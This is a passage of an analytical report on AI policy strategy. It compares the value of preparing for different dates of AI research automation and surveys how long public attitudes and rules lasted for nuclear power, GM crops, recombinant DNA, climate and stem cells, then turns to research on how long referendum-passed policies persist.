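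A donor's money may buy more AI safety research later. A charity that wants to hire fifty good AI safety researchers in 2027 will struggle to find them. If AI systems can at some point do this research at a human level while people can still control them, donors could pay for as many AI researchers as the available computers can run. This would be a strong reason for donors to save some of their money. Campaign groups would benefit much less, since members of Congress may not want to meet with an AI system that lobbies them.

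### Three dates for automated AI research

Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* is the newsletter version of the research note that contains the 2027 scenario. In it, MacAskill and Mia Taylor consider three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research. They compare the dates by "leverage", meaning how much good a person could expect to do if a given date turned out to be correct, and leave aside how likely each date is.

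| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading country | Very likely the US | Probably the US, possibly China | The US or China, about equally likely |
| Use of AI before then | Limited outside software | A decade of spread through the economy | Deeply integrated |
| Progress after automation | Very fast | Probably slower | Probably slower still |

Many people working on AI safety hold stakes in AI companies, so in the 2027 scenario the field would have plenty of money but too little time to spend most of it well. By 2035 a slump in AI might have ruined today's leading companies, or a government project might have overtaken them. By 2045 the field would have had almost twenty more years to learn and save, but it might have few good ways to spend the money if other funders had arrived or the most important work had moved to China.

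MacAskill and Taylor distinguish two ways of improving the long-term future. One is to make it less likely that AI systems take control from people. The other is to make the future better if they don't, for example by preventing a coup. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding an AI takeover and *K* the value of the future if people avoid it, on a scale from 0 (as bad as a takeover) to 1 (the best achievable future). If someone's work raises *P* from *P*₀ to *P*₁ and *K* from *K*₀ to *K*₁, the gain is

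(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀).

The first half, the benefit of reducing takeover risk, depends on how good the future would otherwise be. Preventing a takeover achieves little if a dictator then seizes power. If *K*₀ is 0.2, for instance, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point gains 0.002. Raising *K* by 0.01, with an 81% chance of avoiding takeover, gains about 0.008, or four times as much, but it might be far harder to do.

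### How good would the future be?

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the value of a future without an AI takeover by multiplying four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier conditions in the table being met. Both treated any future that isn't nearly ideal as worth almost nothing, an assumption they admit is too strong.

| Condition | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
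|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls almost everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other lasting catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Those people reason and bargain well | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

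Both rate the 2035 scenario highest. If AI research were automated in 2027, progress might be so fast that a small group could seize power before anyone could stop it. By 2045, China would be more likely to lead, and both think Chinese dominance would carry a much higher risk of extreme concentration of power. Forethought concludes from these estimates that the future is worth about 30–50% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027, and 55–90% more than in 2045.

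The top of the second range seems to come from an arithmetic mistake. The note gives Taylor's total for 2045 as 0.14, but the four probabilities multiply to nearly 0.16. With the correct products, the order doesn't change, and 2035 comes out about 60–75% better than 2045.

Some of the inputs have a visible derivation. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every rival, and a 50% chance that this would lead to extreme concentration of power. For the US the figures are 85% and 22%. The risk is therefore

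0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22 = 0.237,

which leaves the 76% in the table. Taylor describes most of the other numbers as "illegible guesses" made after thinking about the considerations.

The gap between the two authors' estimates is also far larger than the gap either finds between dates. Taylor's value for each scenario is about four or five times MacAskill's, largely because MacAskill is much more pessimistic about whether people with good values will have power. Before the exercise, both thought later automation would probably lead to a better future. Afterwards, they wrote that making the estimates on a different day could easily have put 2027 first. The estimates help show which assumptions matter, especially those about China, but the difference between 0.21 and 0.27 is too unreliable to base a career choice on.

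### Different answers for different work

The estimates give a rough test for people trying to prevent an AI takeover. Assuming the two dates are equally likely, someone who could reduce the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should focus on 2027 if they could reduce it by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points in that scenario. MacAskill and Taylor think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well pass this test. Money is harder to use at short notice, so they advise funders to focus on dates closer to 2035.

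MacAskill and Taylor tentatively recommend that people trying to improve the future in other ways plan for later dates, such as 2045, although some long-term projects have to start early. This work is useful only if humanity avoids a takeover. They think humanity is more likely to avoid one if AI develops slowly, because governments and researchers would have longer to prepare, and weaker AI systems that people already trusted could help supervise stronger ones. But today's AI may be unusually safe because it learns from human writing, and whatever replaces it by 2045 might be less safe.

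It is less clear whether people could improve the future more by then. They would understand the problems better, but they might have lost access to the people in charge. Many AI safety researchers now work at or with the leading companies. They would lose much of this influence if a government took over the most advanced projects or China moved ahead. Someone with an unusual concern, such as whether AI systems can suffer, may get a hearing more easily at an AI company now than at a defence ministry in 2045.

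Delaney says that if the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to arguments for AI safety rules, effort that produces results under a later government looks better. This consideration has weakened since the White House began testing new models and Democrats won Congress. Delaney also points out that the best focus depends on how likely a person thinks catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it is unlikely may find that most of the remaining risk lies in worlds where AI arrives very soon, and should concentrate on those. Someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain if AI comes soon may do more good by preparing for a late arrival, when success is more likely.

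Delaney leans towards planning for a fairly early arrival, around the date by which a forecaster gives it a 30% chance. But he thinks different people should plan for different dates, even if they agree on the forecast. An official who can change how the government tests models next month should concentrate on the next few years. A 16-year-old interested in the same problem will be 35 in 2045 and has time to get a degree first.

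## How long attitudes to earlier technologies lasted

Nuclear power, genetically modified crops and a few other disputed technologies have been political issues for much longer than AI, so their histories can show whether hostile or worried attitudes last for decades. The main questions for each are what shaped people's attitudes, how long those attitudes lasted, what reversed them, and whether the rules followed public opinion.

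One well-known theory predicts that public alarm usually fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" in "Up and Down with Ecology", an essay about the American environmental movement. The cycle has five stages:

1. Experts worry about a problem, but the public pays little attention.
2. A dramatic event alarms people, who feel confident that the country can solve the problem.
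3. They realise what a solution would cost and who would have to pay.
4. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue takes over.
5. The problem gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that the alarm produced carry on working.

Because of the last stage, a brief alarm can have lasting effects if it leaves an institution behind. Downs didn't expect every issue to go through the cycle. He thought it was most likely for problems that hurt a minority, came from arrangements that benefited many other people, and weren't exciting enough to hold the public's attention for long.

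### Nuclear power in the United States

Most Americans with an opinion supported nuclear power in the 1970s. According to Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, supporters had once outnumbered opponents by three to one, and still did so by two to one in October 1978. The following March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation and killed nobody, but it caused a national scare. In April 1986 a far worse accident destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine. Gallup asked Americans about nuclear power before and after both accidents:

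| | June 1976 | April 1979 | June 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a nuclear plant in their area | 45% | 60% | 73% |
| Want nuclear operations cut back until rules are stricter | 40% | 66% | 66% |

By 1980 the share who wanted operations cut back had fallen to 55%. In about a year, it had lost 11 of the 26 points it gained after Three Mile Island, much as Downs would have predicted. But opposition then rose again.

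The sociologist Eugene Rosa, who compiled decades of polls, seems to have had two explanations for why Americans turned against nuclear power. In *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, he wrote that Three Mile Island left the public ambivalent and Chernobyl turned it firmly against nuclear power. However, IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* reports his finding that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe, and that Chernobyl had little effect. Gallup's polls from 1979 and 1986 are consistent with either explanation.

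How long opposition to nuclear power lasted depends on which poll question is used to measure it. In a March 1999 poll that Rosa cites, 60% of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants and 26% were in favour. But Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* reports that in 1994, 57% favoured using nuclear energy for electricity. Someone can consistently want existing plants to keep running and oppose building new ones.

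Support on Gallup's question then fell, and opinion was evenly divided in 2001. Support rose to 62% in 2010. In 2016 a majority opposed nuclear energy for the only time in the series, but by March 2025 support was back at 61%. Gallup attributes the 2016 low mostly to cheap oil and gas, which made nuclear power seem unnecessary, although the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan had happened in 2011.

People are slower to accept a nuclear plant near their own homes. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 53% of respondents in March 2026 would oppose one in their area, down from 63% in 2001 but still above the 45% of 1976, when the question was worded differently. In the same survey, 46% wanted the country to put more emphasis on nuclear power, the highest share since Gallup first asked in 2013.

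No company started building a new American reactor between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. The decline began before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. By September 1974 utilities had deferred 70 reactors on order and cancelled nine more, because they expected to sell less electricity and many were short of money (American Nuclear Society, *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*). In 1978 a utility cancelled two floating reactors planned for the coast of New Jersey (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Canceled Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors*).

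The accident added to the nuclear industry's existing problems. Regulators tightened the safety rules, as two-thirds of the public wanted, and projects became slower and more expensive. But public opinion can't explain the whole gap in construction. Most Americans supported nuclear energy again by 1994, but companies still waited nearly twenty years to start building, partly because gas plants were cheaper.

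### Germany's reversals

The same accident affected other countries very differently. Resources for the Future's *The accident heard around the world* found large increases in opposition in Sweden and Canada, very little change in West Germany and Japan, and perhaps a fall in France. The political effect of a warning depends largely on what a country already thinks and on who is ready to make use of the event.

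In West Germany, Chernobyl had the effect that Three Mile Island had not. The Green Party, founded in 1980, campaigned hard against nuclear power and joined the Social Democrats in the national government in 1998. That government agreed with the power companies in 2000 to phase out nuclear power gradually, and made the agreement law in 2002. *The nuclear phase-out in Germany*, from BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste, explains that the law allowed each plant to generate a fixed amount of electricity, corresponding to an average lifetime of 32 years. The law also banned new plants.

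A coalition of Germany's Christian Democrats and Free Democrats, who supported nuclear power, took office in 2009 and extended the reactors' lives in December 2010. According to OSW, a Polish research institute, this postponed the exit from nuclear power from the early 2020s to the 2030s. The extension lasted about three months. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began, the same government, led by Angela Merkel, suspended it. By August the government had cancelled the extension, and eight reactors had lost their permission to operate.

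An election explains the 2010 reversal but not the 2011 one, because the same people were still in office. The exit has since survived several changes of government. Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused an energy crisis in 2022, but the last three reactors ran for only a few extra months and closed on 15 April 2023.

German opinion has since moved back towards nuclear power. A poll reported in Shelton's *German poll* (2025) found 55% in favour of returning to it. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said he regrets the exit, but in March 2026 he called it "irreversible", according to Brussels Signal's *Merz says Germany's nuclear phaseout 'irreversible' but experts disagree* (2026).

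Three months later, a group of former plant managers disagreed, telling the government that restarting the most recently closed reactors was technically feasible. A report they relied on, written with a pronuclear campaign group, concluded that up to 14 reactors could run again (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026). The former managers are not neutral, and they admit that the plants' owners currently have no interest in restarting them.

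Merz's obstacle is at least partly political. DW's *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says* (2026) points out that his coalition partners, the Social Democrats, oppose nuclear power. To change the law without them, he would need the votes of the far-right AfD, with which he refuses to work. Meanwhile, workers are dismantling the reactors, and each year of this work makes it harder for parliament to reverse the phase-out without a very expensive construction project.

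### Sweden's slow change of course

Sweden built its reactors unusually fast, connecting twelve large ones to the grid in thirteen years (Pawlik and Zylka, 2026, *Swedish Nuclear Energy Renaissance*). After Three Mile Island, the main parties held a referendum, partly to keep the issue out of the 1979 election. All three options on the ballot in March 1980 were ways of phasing out nuclear power. Parliament then set 2010 as the target for closing every plant.

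But Sweden went on opening reactors, because voters had preferred to finish those under construction and use them for their normal working lives. Six of its twelve reactors entered commercial service in the 1980s. After Chernobyl the government planned to start closing reactors in 1995, but abandoned the plan in 1991 under pressure from trade unions. The first reactor closed under the phase-out in 1999, at Barsebäck near Copenhagen, and the second reactor there closed in 2005.

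By then the Centre Party, which had started the antinuclear campaign in the 1970s, was changing its position. Electricity prices were rising, and its leaders said tackling climate change had to take priority over closing reactors. The party joined a centre-right government the next year. In February 2009 that government announced it would end the nuclear phase-out, a policy that Bergenäs's *Sweden reverses nuclear phase-out* describes as almost three decades old. Parliament narrowly approved the change in June 2010.

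Reactors continued to close after parliament repealed the phase-out. Sweden had introduced a special tax on nuclear capacity in the late 1990s, and later governments raised it several times. By 2008 the tax made up about a quarter of the cost of running a reactor, according to *Nuclear Power in Sweden* by the World Nuclear Association, which represents the industry. Electricity prices then fell, and regulators required costly new cooling systems. In 2015 the owners decided to close four more reactors. A five-party agreement in 2016 got rid of the tax, but the owners kept to their plans, and the last of the four closed in December 2020, ten years after the repeal.

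Since 2022 Sweden has moved further in the other direction. The government wants the equivalent of ten new reactors by 2045, and the Swedish Ministry of Finance's *Sweden takes next major step towards new nuclear power* (2026) announced that the state would own 60% of the company planning the first of them. The government is also considering giving companies a right to compensation if future politicians cancel reactors under construction. The policy has already survived one election. Cunnane (2026), in *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*, reports that the four-party coalition formed in November, which includes the Centre Party, will continue the expansion.

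### What came back and what didn't

Opinion recovered in the two countries with recent polls and among the governing parties in the third, Sweden, but most of the lost capacity did not return.

Nuclear plants supplied about a quarter of Germany's electricity before Fukushima. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Germany*, nine reactors with 12 gigawatts of capacity remained at the end of 2011, and three with 4 gigawatts remained in January 2022. None remained after April 2023.

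Sweden closed six of its twelve large reactors, but it lost less than half of its nuclear capacity because engineers upgraded the remaining reactors. By the end of 2008, the upgrades had added about 1,050 megawatts, nearly as much as the 1,200 lost when the two reactors at Barsebäck closed. The four later closures were harder to make up for. When a new government asked in 2022 whether two of those four reactors could restart, their owner, Vattenfall, concluded that this was neither feasible nor desirable.

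In the United States, the loss consisted mainly of unfinished reactors. According to the trade magazine POWER, by 1983 utilities had delayed or cancelled 100 units, nearly 45% of the capacity they had ordered, after spending about $10 billion on the scrapped projects. Utilities had ordered much of this capacity to meet growth in demand that never happened, so only part of it counts as a loss caused by public opinion.

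Reactors take much longer to build than to close. A government can close one in days, as Germany did, but Vattenfall began studying new reactors in Sweden in 2020 and expects the first power in the mid-2030s. An attitude that lasts ten years can therefore affect a country's electricity supply for thirty. Opposition to nuclear power would have done much less damage if governments had kept unused reactors in working order until they were sure they wanted to close them permanently, though that would have cost money and annoyed the people who had campaigned for closure.

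### Genetically modified crops

Europe's attitude to genetically modified crops formed in the late 1990s and has lasted for most of three decades. Several countries banned crops that the EU had already approved. The EU then stopped approving new ones in October 1998, and in June 1999 five environment ministers said they would block approvals until there were rules on labelling and tracing (Government of Canada, *Dispute Settlement*).

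The European Commission never accepted that it had a moratorium on GMOs. It called the claim "self-evidently untrue", according to CORDIS's *WTO panel rules EU moratorium on GMOs was illegal*. A World Trade Organization panel found that there had been one and that bans in six member states broke trade rules. The ruling didn't make Europeans want the crops. Approvals had restarted in 2004, after the EU adopted labelling rules, but the GM crop it approved for cultivation in 2010, a potato for making industrial starch, was only the second in twelve years.

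American farmers adopted genetically modified (GM) crops with little public objection. By 2009, GM varieties covered 91% of soybean acreage and 85% of maize acreage, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Agricultural Biotechnology* (2010). American regulators judged a crop by its characteristics rather than how it was produced, so a GM tomato that resembled an ordinary one needed no special label.

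A series of unrelated food scandals apparently set Europeans' attitude to the crops, which had not harmed anyone there. British officials had insisted that people couldn't catch "mad cow disease" from beef, until evidence in 1996 linked it to a fatal human illness. In 1999 inspectors found dioxin, a toxic chemical, in Belgian meat and eggs. Consumers who had just learned not to trust assurances about beef had little reason to believe similar assurances about maize. Americans had more confidence in their food regulators at the time.

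Europe has now partly relaxed its position on a newer technology, gene editing, which can make small changes to a plant's own DNA without adding genes from another species. In 2026 the EU's governments and parliament adopted a regulation that treats some of these plants much like conventional ones, provided the same changes could have occurred naturally or through ordinary breeding (Lithuanian Ministry of Environment, *European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques*, 2026). Countries can still ban the cultivation of other gene-edited plants, and the rules will not apply for another two years, according to ISAAA's *European Parliament Approves New Rules for Genomic Techniques in Agriculture*.

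The official reasons for the new rules were food security, competitiveness and less dependence on other countries (ERA Portal Austria, *Council adopts new rules to boost sustainable and competitive EU food systems*, 2026). Politicians left most of the restrictions on older GM crops in place and put the new plants in a different legal category, so nobody had to admit that the old fears were exaggerated. This may be the easiest way to change policy when attitudes are entrenched, but it took 28 years and required a new technique.

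### Recombinant DNA

Fears about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, faded much faster. In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments because bacteria carrying new genes might escape and spread disease. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should wait.

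The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned each of the others to one of four levels of laboratory containment. They were binding only on institutions that took NIH money, though companies generally followed them too.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments that the NIH permitted. It then asked a board of ordinary residents to study the research. The board recommended letting the work go ahead under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's, and the council agreed in February 1977. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate the research that year, but none passed.

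The fears weakened because scientists could test them. Researchers found that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut and would be hard to turn into a strain that causes epidemics. In one experiment, Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and colleagues put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its guidelines at the end of 1978 and several more times over the next few years. By 1982 Americans with diabetes could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

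Recombinant DNA fits Downs's cycle better than any other case here. A burst of alarm produced rules, the alarm faded within about five years, and the NIH's committee continued to review experiments. The alarm faded partly because researchers had evidence that the main danger was smaller than they had feared, not only because the public got bored. Biologists who wanted to get on with their work had a strong incentive to publicise that evidence, and companies had begun to see how much money the technique could make.

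Asilomar is a popular model for AI governance, but its success depended on the field being small. A few hundred people did most of the relevant work, largely with money from one agency. The bacteria also didn't get more capable every year, so an experiment in 1977 was still good evidence in 1982. Regulators learn much less about a new AI model from a safety test of the one it replaced.

### Climate change

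Attitudes can harden instead of fading, as they did with climate change. American politicians didn't divide neatly over it at first. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect, and in 1992 he signed the United Nations climate convention, which the Senate approved within months.

Republican and Democratic voters also once held similar views on climate change. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright compared surveys over a decade and found that in 1998 just under half of Republicans and just under half of Democrats thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans. In early 2020 the Pew Research Center asked whether climate change should be a top priority for the president and Congress, and 78% of Democrats said yes, compared with 21% of Republicans.

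The partisan gap has kept growing on some related questions. In Gallup's surveys since 2011, an average of 55% of Republicans have wanted the country to emphasise fossil fuels over alternatives such as wind and solar. In March 2025 a record 79% did, compared with 7% of Democrats. A year later, 81% of Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents wanted more emphasis on wind power, compared with 22% on the Republican side. The gap on nuclear power was only 10 points, the smallest for any energy source.

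McCright and Dunlap date the broader split over environmental protection to the early 1990s. They suggest that conservative activists turned against environmental regulation after the Soviet Union collapsed and international environmental agreements seemed to threaten free markets. Fossil fuel companies and conservative research institutes also spent heavily to cast doubt on climate science. Al Gore's prominence probably made climate change look more like a Democratic cause, though his fame could also be a result of the split.

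Ordinary voters know little about most technical subjects, so many adopt the views of politicians they already trust. Once a party's politicians agree on a position, new evidence has little effect on these voters unless the politicians accept it. This helps explain why two decades of rising temperatures did not bring the parties closer on climate change, whereas mouse experiments calmed the argument over recombinant DNA within a few years.

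The partisan split over climate policy wasn't inevitable, or at least not early on. In 2008 the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, proposed a limit on greenhouse gas emissions with tradable permits. A year later eight House Republicans voted for a similar bill, which never passed the Senate. In 2022 Congress passed its largest climate law without a single Republican vote. The parties took roughly twenty years to separate almost completely, and during that time the outcome could perhaps have been different.

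Climate rules have followed the party in power more closely than they have followed average public opinion. The US joined the Paris climate agreement under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and began to leave again on the first day of Trump's second term. Companies planning power stations that would run for forty years have had to guess which of these policies would apply for most of that time.

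### Embryonic stem cells

Funding for embryonic stem cell research also changed with the president, though the dispute ended differently. These cells can turn into almost any type of tissue, but researchers obtain them by destroying human embryos. On 9 August 2001, George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed. More than 60 supposedly qualified, but only about 20 turned out to be available and usable.

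In the years after Bush limited federal funding for embryonic stem cell research in 2001, most polls found more Americans in favour of the research than against it. Congress passed bills to loosen the limit in 2006 and 2007, and Bush vetoed both. Obama removed the limit by executive order on 9 March 2009, seven weeks after taking office. The limit had depended on Bush's moral judgement, so a change of president could end it without a sudden change in public opinion.

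Obama's policy survived Trump's first term, which suggests the dispute had become much less intense. One reason was that in 2007 researchers in Japan and the US made human skin cells behave much like embryonic stem cells, which gave laboratories an alternative that destroyed no embryos. California's voters had also approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004, so the federal limit never stopped the field entirely.

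Through all these changes, Congress kept a ban on federal money for research in which scientists destroy embryos, which it has renewed in its annual spending bills since 1996. Bush and Obama disagreed about what scientists could do with existing cells, but both worked within this ban. An AI rule in an obscure spending clause could likewise last much longer than an executive order, which may prove as easy to undo as Bush's limit.

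### Durations compared

| Attitude or policy | Years | Length | What ended it | Fits Downs's cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US majority opposition to nuclear energy | From 1979 or later to 1994 or earlier | At most 15 years | Fading memories, perhaps | Partly, with revivals |
| No new US reactors begun | 1977–2013 | 36 years | New orders after a long slump | No, mainly economics |
| Germany's longer reactor lifetimes | 2010–2011 | 3 months | Fukushima | No |
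| Germany's renewed nuclear exit | Since 2011 | 15 years so far | Still in force | No |
| Sweden's nuclear phase-out | 1980–2010 | 30 years | Climate change and electricity prices | Partly |
| EU halt on GM approvals | 1998–2004 | 6 years | Labelling rules and trade pressure | No, the wariness continued |
| EU wariness of altered crops | 1998–2026 | 28 years | A newer technique, and only in part | No |
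| Alarm over recombinant DNA | 1974 to about 1979 | 5 years | Evidence of lower risk | Yes |
| US party split over climate | Since the early 1990s | Over 30 years so far | Still growing on some questions | No |
| Bush's limit on stem cell funding | 2001–2009 | 7½ years | A new president | Attention faded later |

Most of these lasted longer than a presidential term, and several lasted longer than a generation of politicians, while the political climate around AI has changed about once every 13 months. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the AI count includes every noticeable change of direction by governments, while most of the long periods in the table contain smaller changes. Sweden's thirty-year phase-out, for example, includes a decision to speed up and a decision not to.

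The dates also involve some judgement. When a majority of Americans opposed nuclear energy depends on which question pollsters asked, and opposition to building more plants seems to have lasted longer. The Swedish phase-out lasted 25 years if it ended when the Centre Party changed its mind in 2005, or 37 if it ended with the abolition of the tax.

Selection bias is a more serious problem. People remember these disputes because they were long or bitter, and hardly anyone writes the history of a technology that worried the public for only eighteen months.

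An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that 100 technologies cause public disputes, of which 90 last two years and 10 last thirty. The average length is

(90 × 2 + 10 × 30) ÷ 100 = 4.8 years.

Now suppose that historians write about nine of the short disputes and nine of the long ones. The average in the history books is

(9 × 2 + 9 × 30) ÷ 18 = 16 years,

more than three times the true figure. The famous cases can therefore show that an attitude is capable of lasting thirty years, but they can't show how often this happens.

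Some of these attitudes haven't ended yet, which creates a smaller bias in the other direction. The split over climate, for example, may last another thirty years. The same few accidents also influenced nuclear policy in all three countries, so the ten cases in the table aren't independent and provide much less evidence than ten independent cases would.

### How AI differs

How long attitudes to AI last probably depends most on how fast the technology changes. People who formed an opinion of nuclear power in 1980 were still judging much the same technology in 2000. AI changes so quickly that a voter who dismissed it two years ago may since have lost work to it or come to rely on it every day. New capabilities have already shifted the politics of AI twice, and Europe's softer rules on gene editing also came with a new technique. Attitudes to AI may therefore fade sooner than the famous cases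 suggest, unless the parties take fixed sides first, as they did on climate.

A technology is harder to give up when the economy depends on it, but countries sometimes give it up anyway. Swedish unions protected nuclear reactors in 1991 because their members' jobs depended on cheap electricity. Germany closed nuclear plants that had supplied a quarter of its power, but it could burn coal, import electricity and build wind farms instead. European farmers could replace genetically modified maize with other varieties. If companies rebuild most of their work around AI, a government that turned against it would have no obvious substitute to offer them.

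A technology's military value probably has the largest effect on whether governments act on public fears about it. GM maize has little military value. Nuclear technology has military uses, but countries learned to separate power stations from weapons. Sweden tried to combine them in a reactor at Marviken that would have made both electricity and plutonium, but abandoned the troubled project in 1970. Germany could later close its civilian reactors without weakening its army. With AI, much the same model can write software for a bank and find targets for an air force, so a government that limited the civilian technology might fear that it was also weakening its military.

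Data centres are the part of the AI industry most like a nuclear plant, because they are large, local and easy to object to. Seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their area, and 48% of Americans would strongly oppose one (Gallup), compared with 34% for a nuclear plant. But a company can build a data centre in a year or two, and if one community refuses it, the company may just build it in another state or country. If opinion recovered, the industry could replace the lost capacity far sooner than Sweden can replace its reactors.

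## Whether rules outlast the governments that made them

Economists and political scientists have tracked large sets of laws, agencies and presidential orders and counted how many survived. These sets include many obscure measures, so they can show how long an ordinary rule lasts, which famous disputes like the one over nuclear power can't. Survival depends heavily on the type of measure. When voters approve a policy, even narrowly, American states usually keep it for generations. But by 1997 politicians had abolished most of the federal agencies created since 1946.

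### A century of close votes

The most useful of these studies is "Persistence in Policy", by Zach Freitas-Groff, an economist then at Stanford University. Policy persistence is how much passing or rejecting a measure now affects whether it is in force decades later. This differs from how long a law stays in force. If a state passes a law that it would otherwise have passed a year later, the law may last a century, but the earlier vote only put it in force a year sooner.

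According to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), Freitas-Groff traced more than 800 policies that American states had put to close referendums since 1900. A referendum counted as close if the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50%.

Using only close votes makes the comparison fair. Popular proposals are more likely to pass and also more likely to survive, so comparing all the winners with all the losers would confuse the effect of passing with the effect of popularity. But a proposal that got 50.5% of the vote is hardly more popular than one that got 49.5%, and rain on election day might have reversed either result. If many more of the narrow winners than the narrow losers are in force forty years later, passing is probably the reason. Statisticians call this method a regression discontinuity design.

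Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum raised a policy's chance of being in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed.

The gap between winning and losing measures is 100 percentage points on the day of the vote, and it shrinks mainly because many of the losing measures pass within a few years or decades. After that it hardly changes. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years and thinks a win probably keeps a policy in place for at least 100 extra years on average. Charities that campaign for new laws have typically assumed about five extra years. The 100-year figure relies on extrapolation, since only the oldest measures in the data were voted on at least a century ago, but five years looks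 far too low.

These policies don't seem to last only because they are too trivial for anyone to repeal. Freitas-Groff rated each policy's impact on a five-point scale and looked at official predictions of how it would change the state's budget, and neither measure made a difference to persistence. States often repeal obsolete policies, so leaving those out made the effect larger.

The results were also similar for policies on different subjects and of different political leanings. So they give no sign that good policies outlast bad ones, which supporters of AI safety rules might hope is true.

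### Why nobody goes back

Freitas-Groff's explanation is that proposals tend to reach the ballot when people are unusually interested in them. After the vote, interest returns to normal, and people who would like to reverse the result turn to other things. Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters change their minds after living with a policy, or that passing a policy creates support for it. A state can therefore keep a rule for decades even though most of its residents would vote against it.

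Winning a vote matters somewhat less for popular measures, because they would probably have passed eventually. In Freitas-Groff's simulations, the effect remaining after 100 years was about a quarter smaller for proposals with more than 55% support, or about 30 percentage points if the usual effect is 40.

The most important finding for AI is that policies on issues of wide interest persist less. Freitas-Groff found that policies tended to persist less if they would directly affect more people or had received more news coverage before the election season, although the effect wasn't dramatic.

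AI has become an issue of this kind, as the ballot measures and campaign spending of November 2026 showed. Interest may not fall much after a vote, since every new model gives people a reason to reopen the argument. An AI law passed in 2027 will probably be less likely to last than a typical state policy. The same is true of a law that stops states from regulating AI, and of a decision to reject a safety bill.

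However, the public cares much more about some parts of AI policy than others. People who campaign against a data centre are unlikely to have an opinion on how a statute defines a frontier model or what a company must write in an incident report. If Freitas-Groff is right, these obscure provisions should last longer than the ones that attract public attention. This supports Leicht's preference for settling the rules on frontier safety before most voters take an interest.

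Even if voters ignore the definitions in an AI rule, the companies it restricts read them, so the definitions are not neglected. Opponents of a typical ballot measure can disperse after the vote, but the leading AI companies employ lobbyists all year round.

A rule can also stay in force after it has stopped having any effect. Freitas-Groff suggests that politics changes policies so slowly that new technology may be a more common reason they stop mattering. That seems especially likely for AI rules that rely on a fixed training threshold.

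### Trying again

Defeat is less final in the short run. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, studied 1,640 local referendums on buying and protecting open land, which 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. They compared municipalities where a referendum narrowly failed with those where one narrowly passed. Over the next five years, the first group held 0.47 more referendums on average and passed 0.28 more. Roughly speaking, nearly half of the defeated campaigns tried again and more than a quarter succeeded.

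This is consistent with Freitas-Groff's result, since in both studies many losers recover early and most never do. Gill and colleagues also found that, on average, the places that lost never caught up in funding. When those places held another vote, they tended to ask for less money than places that had won, though this pattern was weaker where the first vote had been close. Spending on land is also easy to propose again, because a town can ask for a smaller sum. A campaign to ban something may not have an equivalent compromise.

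Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation have revived failed proposals. California passed SB 53, a milder bill, a year after the veto of SB 1047. After the Senate defeated a ban on state AI laws, a three-year version appeared in a House draft. Freitas-Groff also noticed, in a smaller set of bills in Congress, that failed proposals often passed later in a weaker form.

If the supporters of a measure will keep trying until they win, a single victory changes less than it seems to. Freitas-Groff estimates that a successful campaign has a larger effect, around 60 points, if its backers would never have tried again. A donor choosing between AI bills should ask who would revive each one if it failed. SB 1047 had plenty of people to revive it, but there might be nobody to revive a proposal to improve one small agency's testing budget.

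### Laws, agencies and presidential orders

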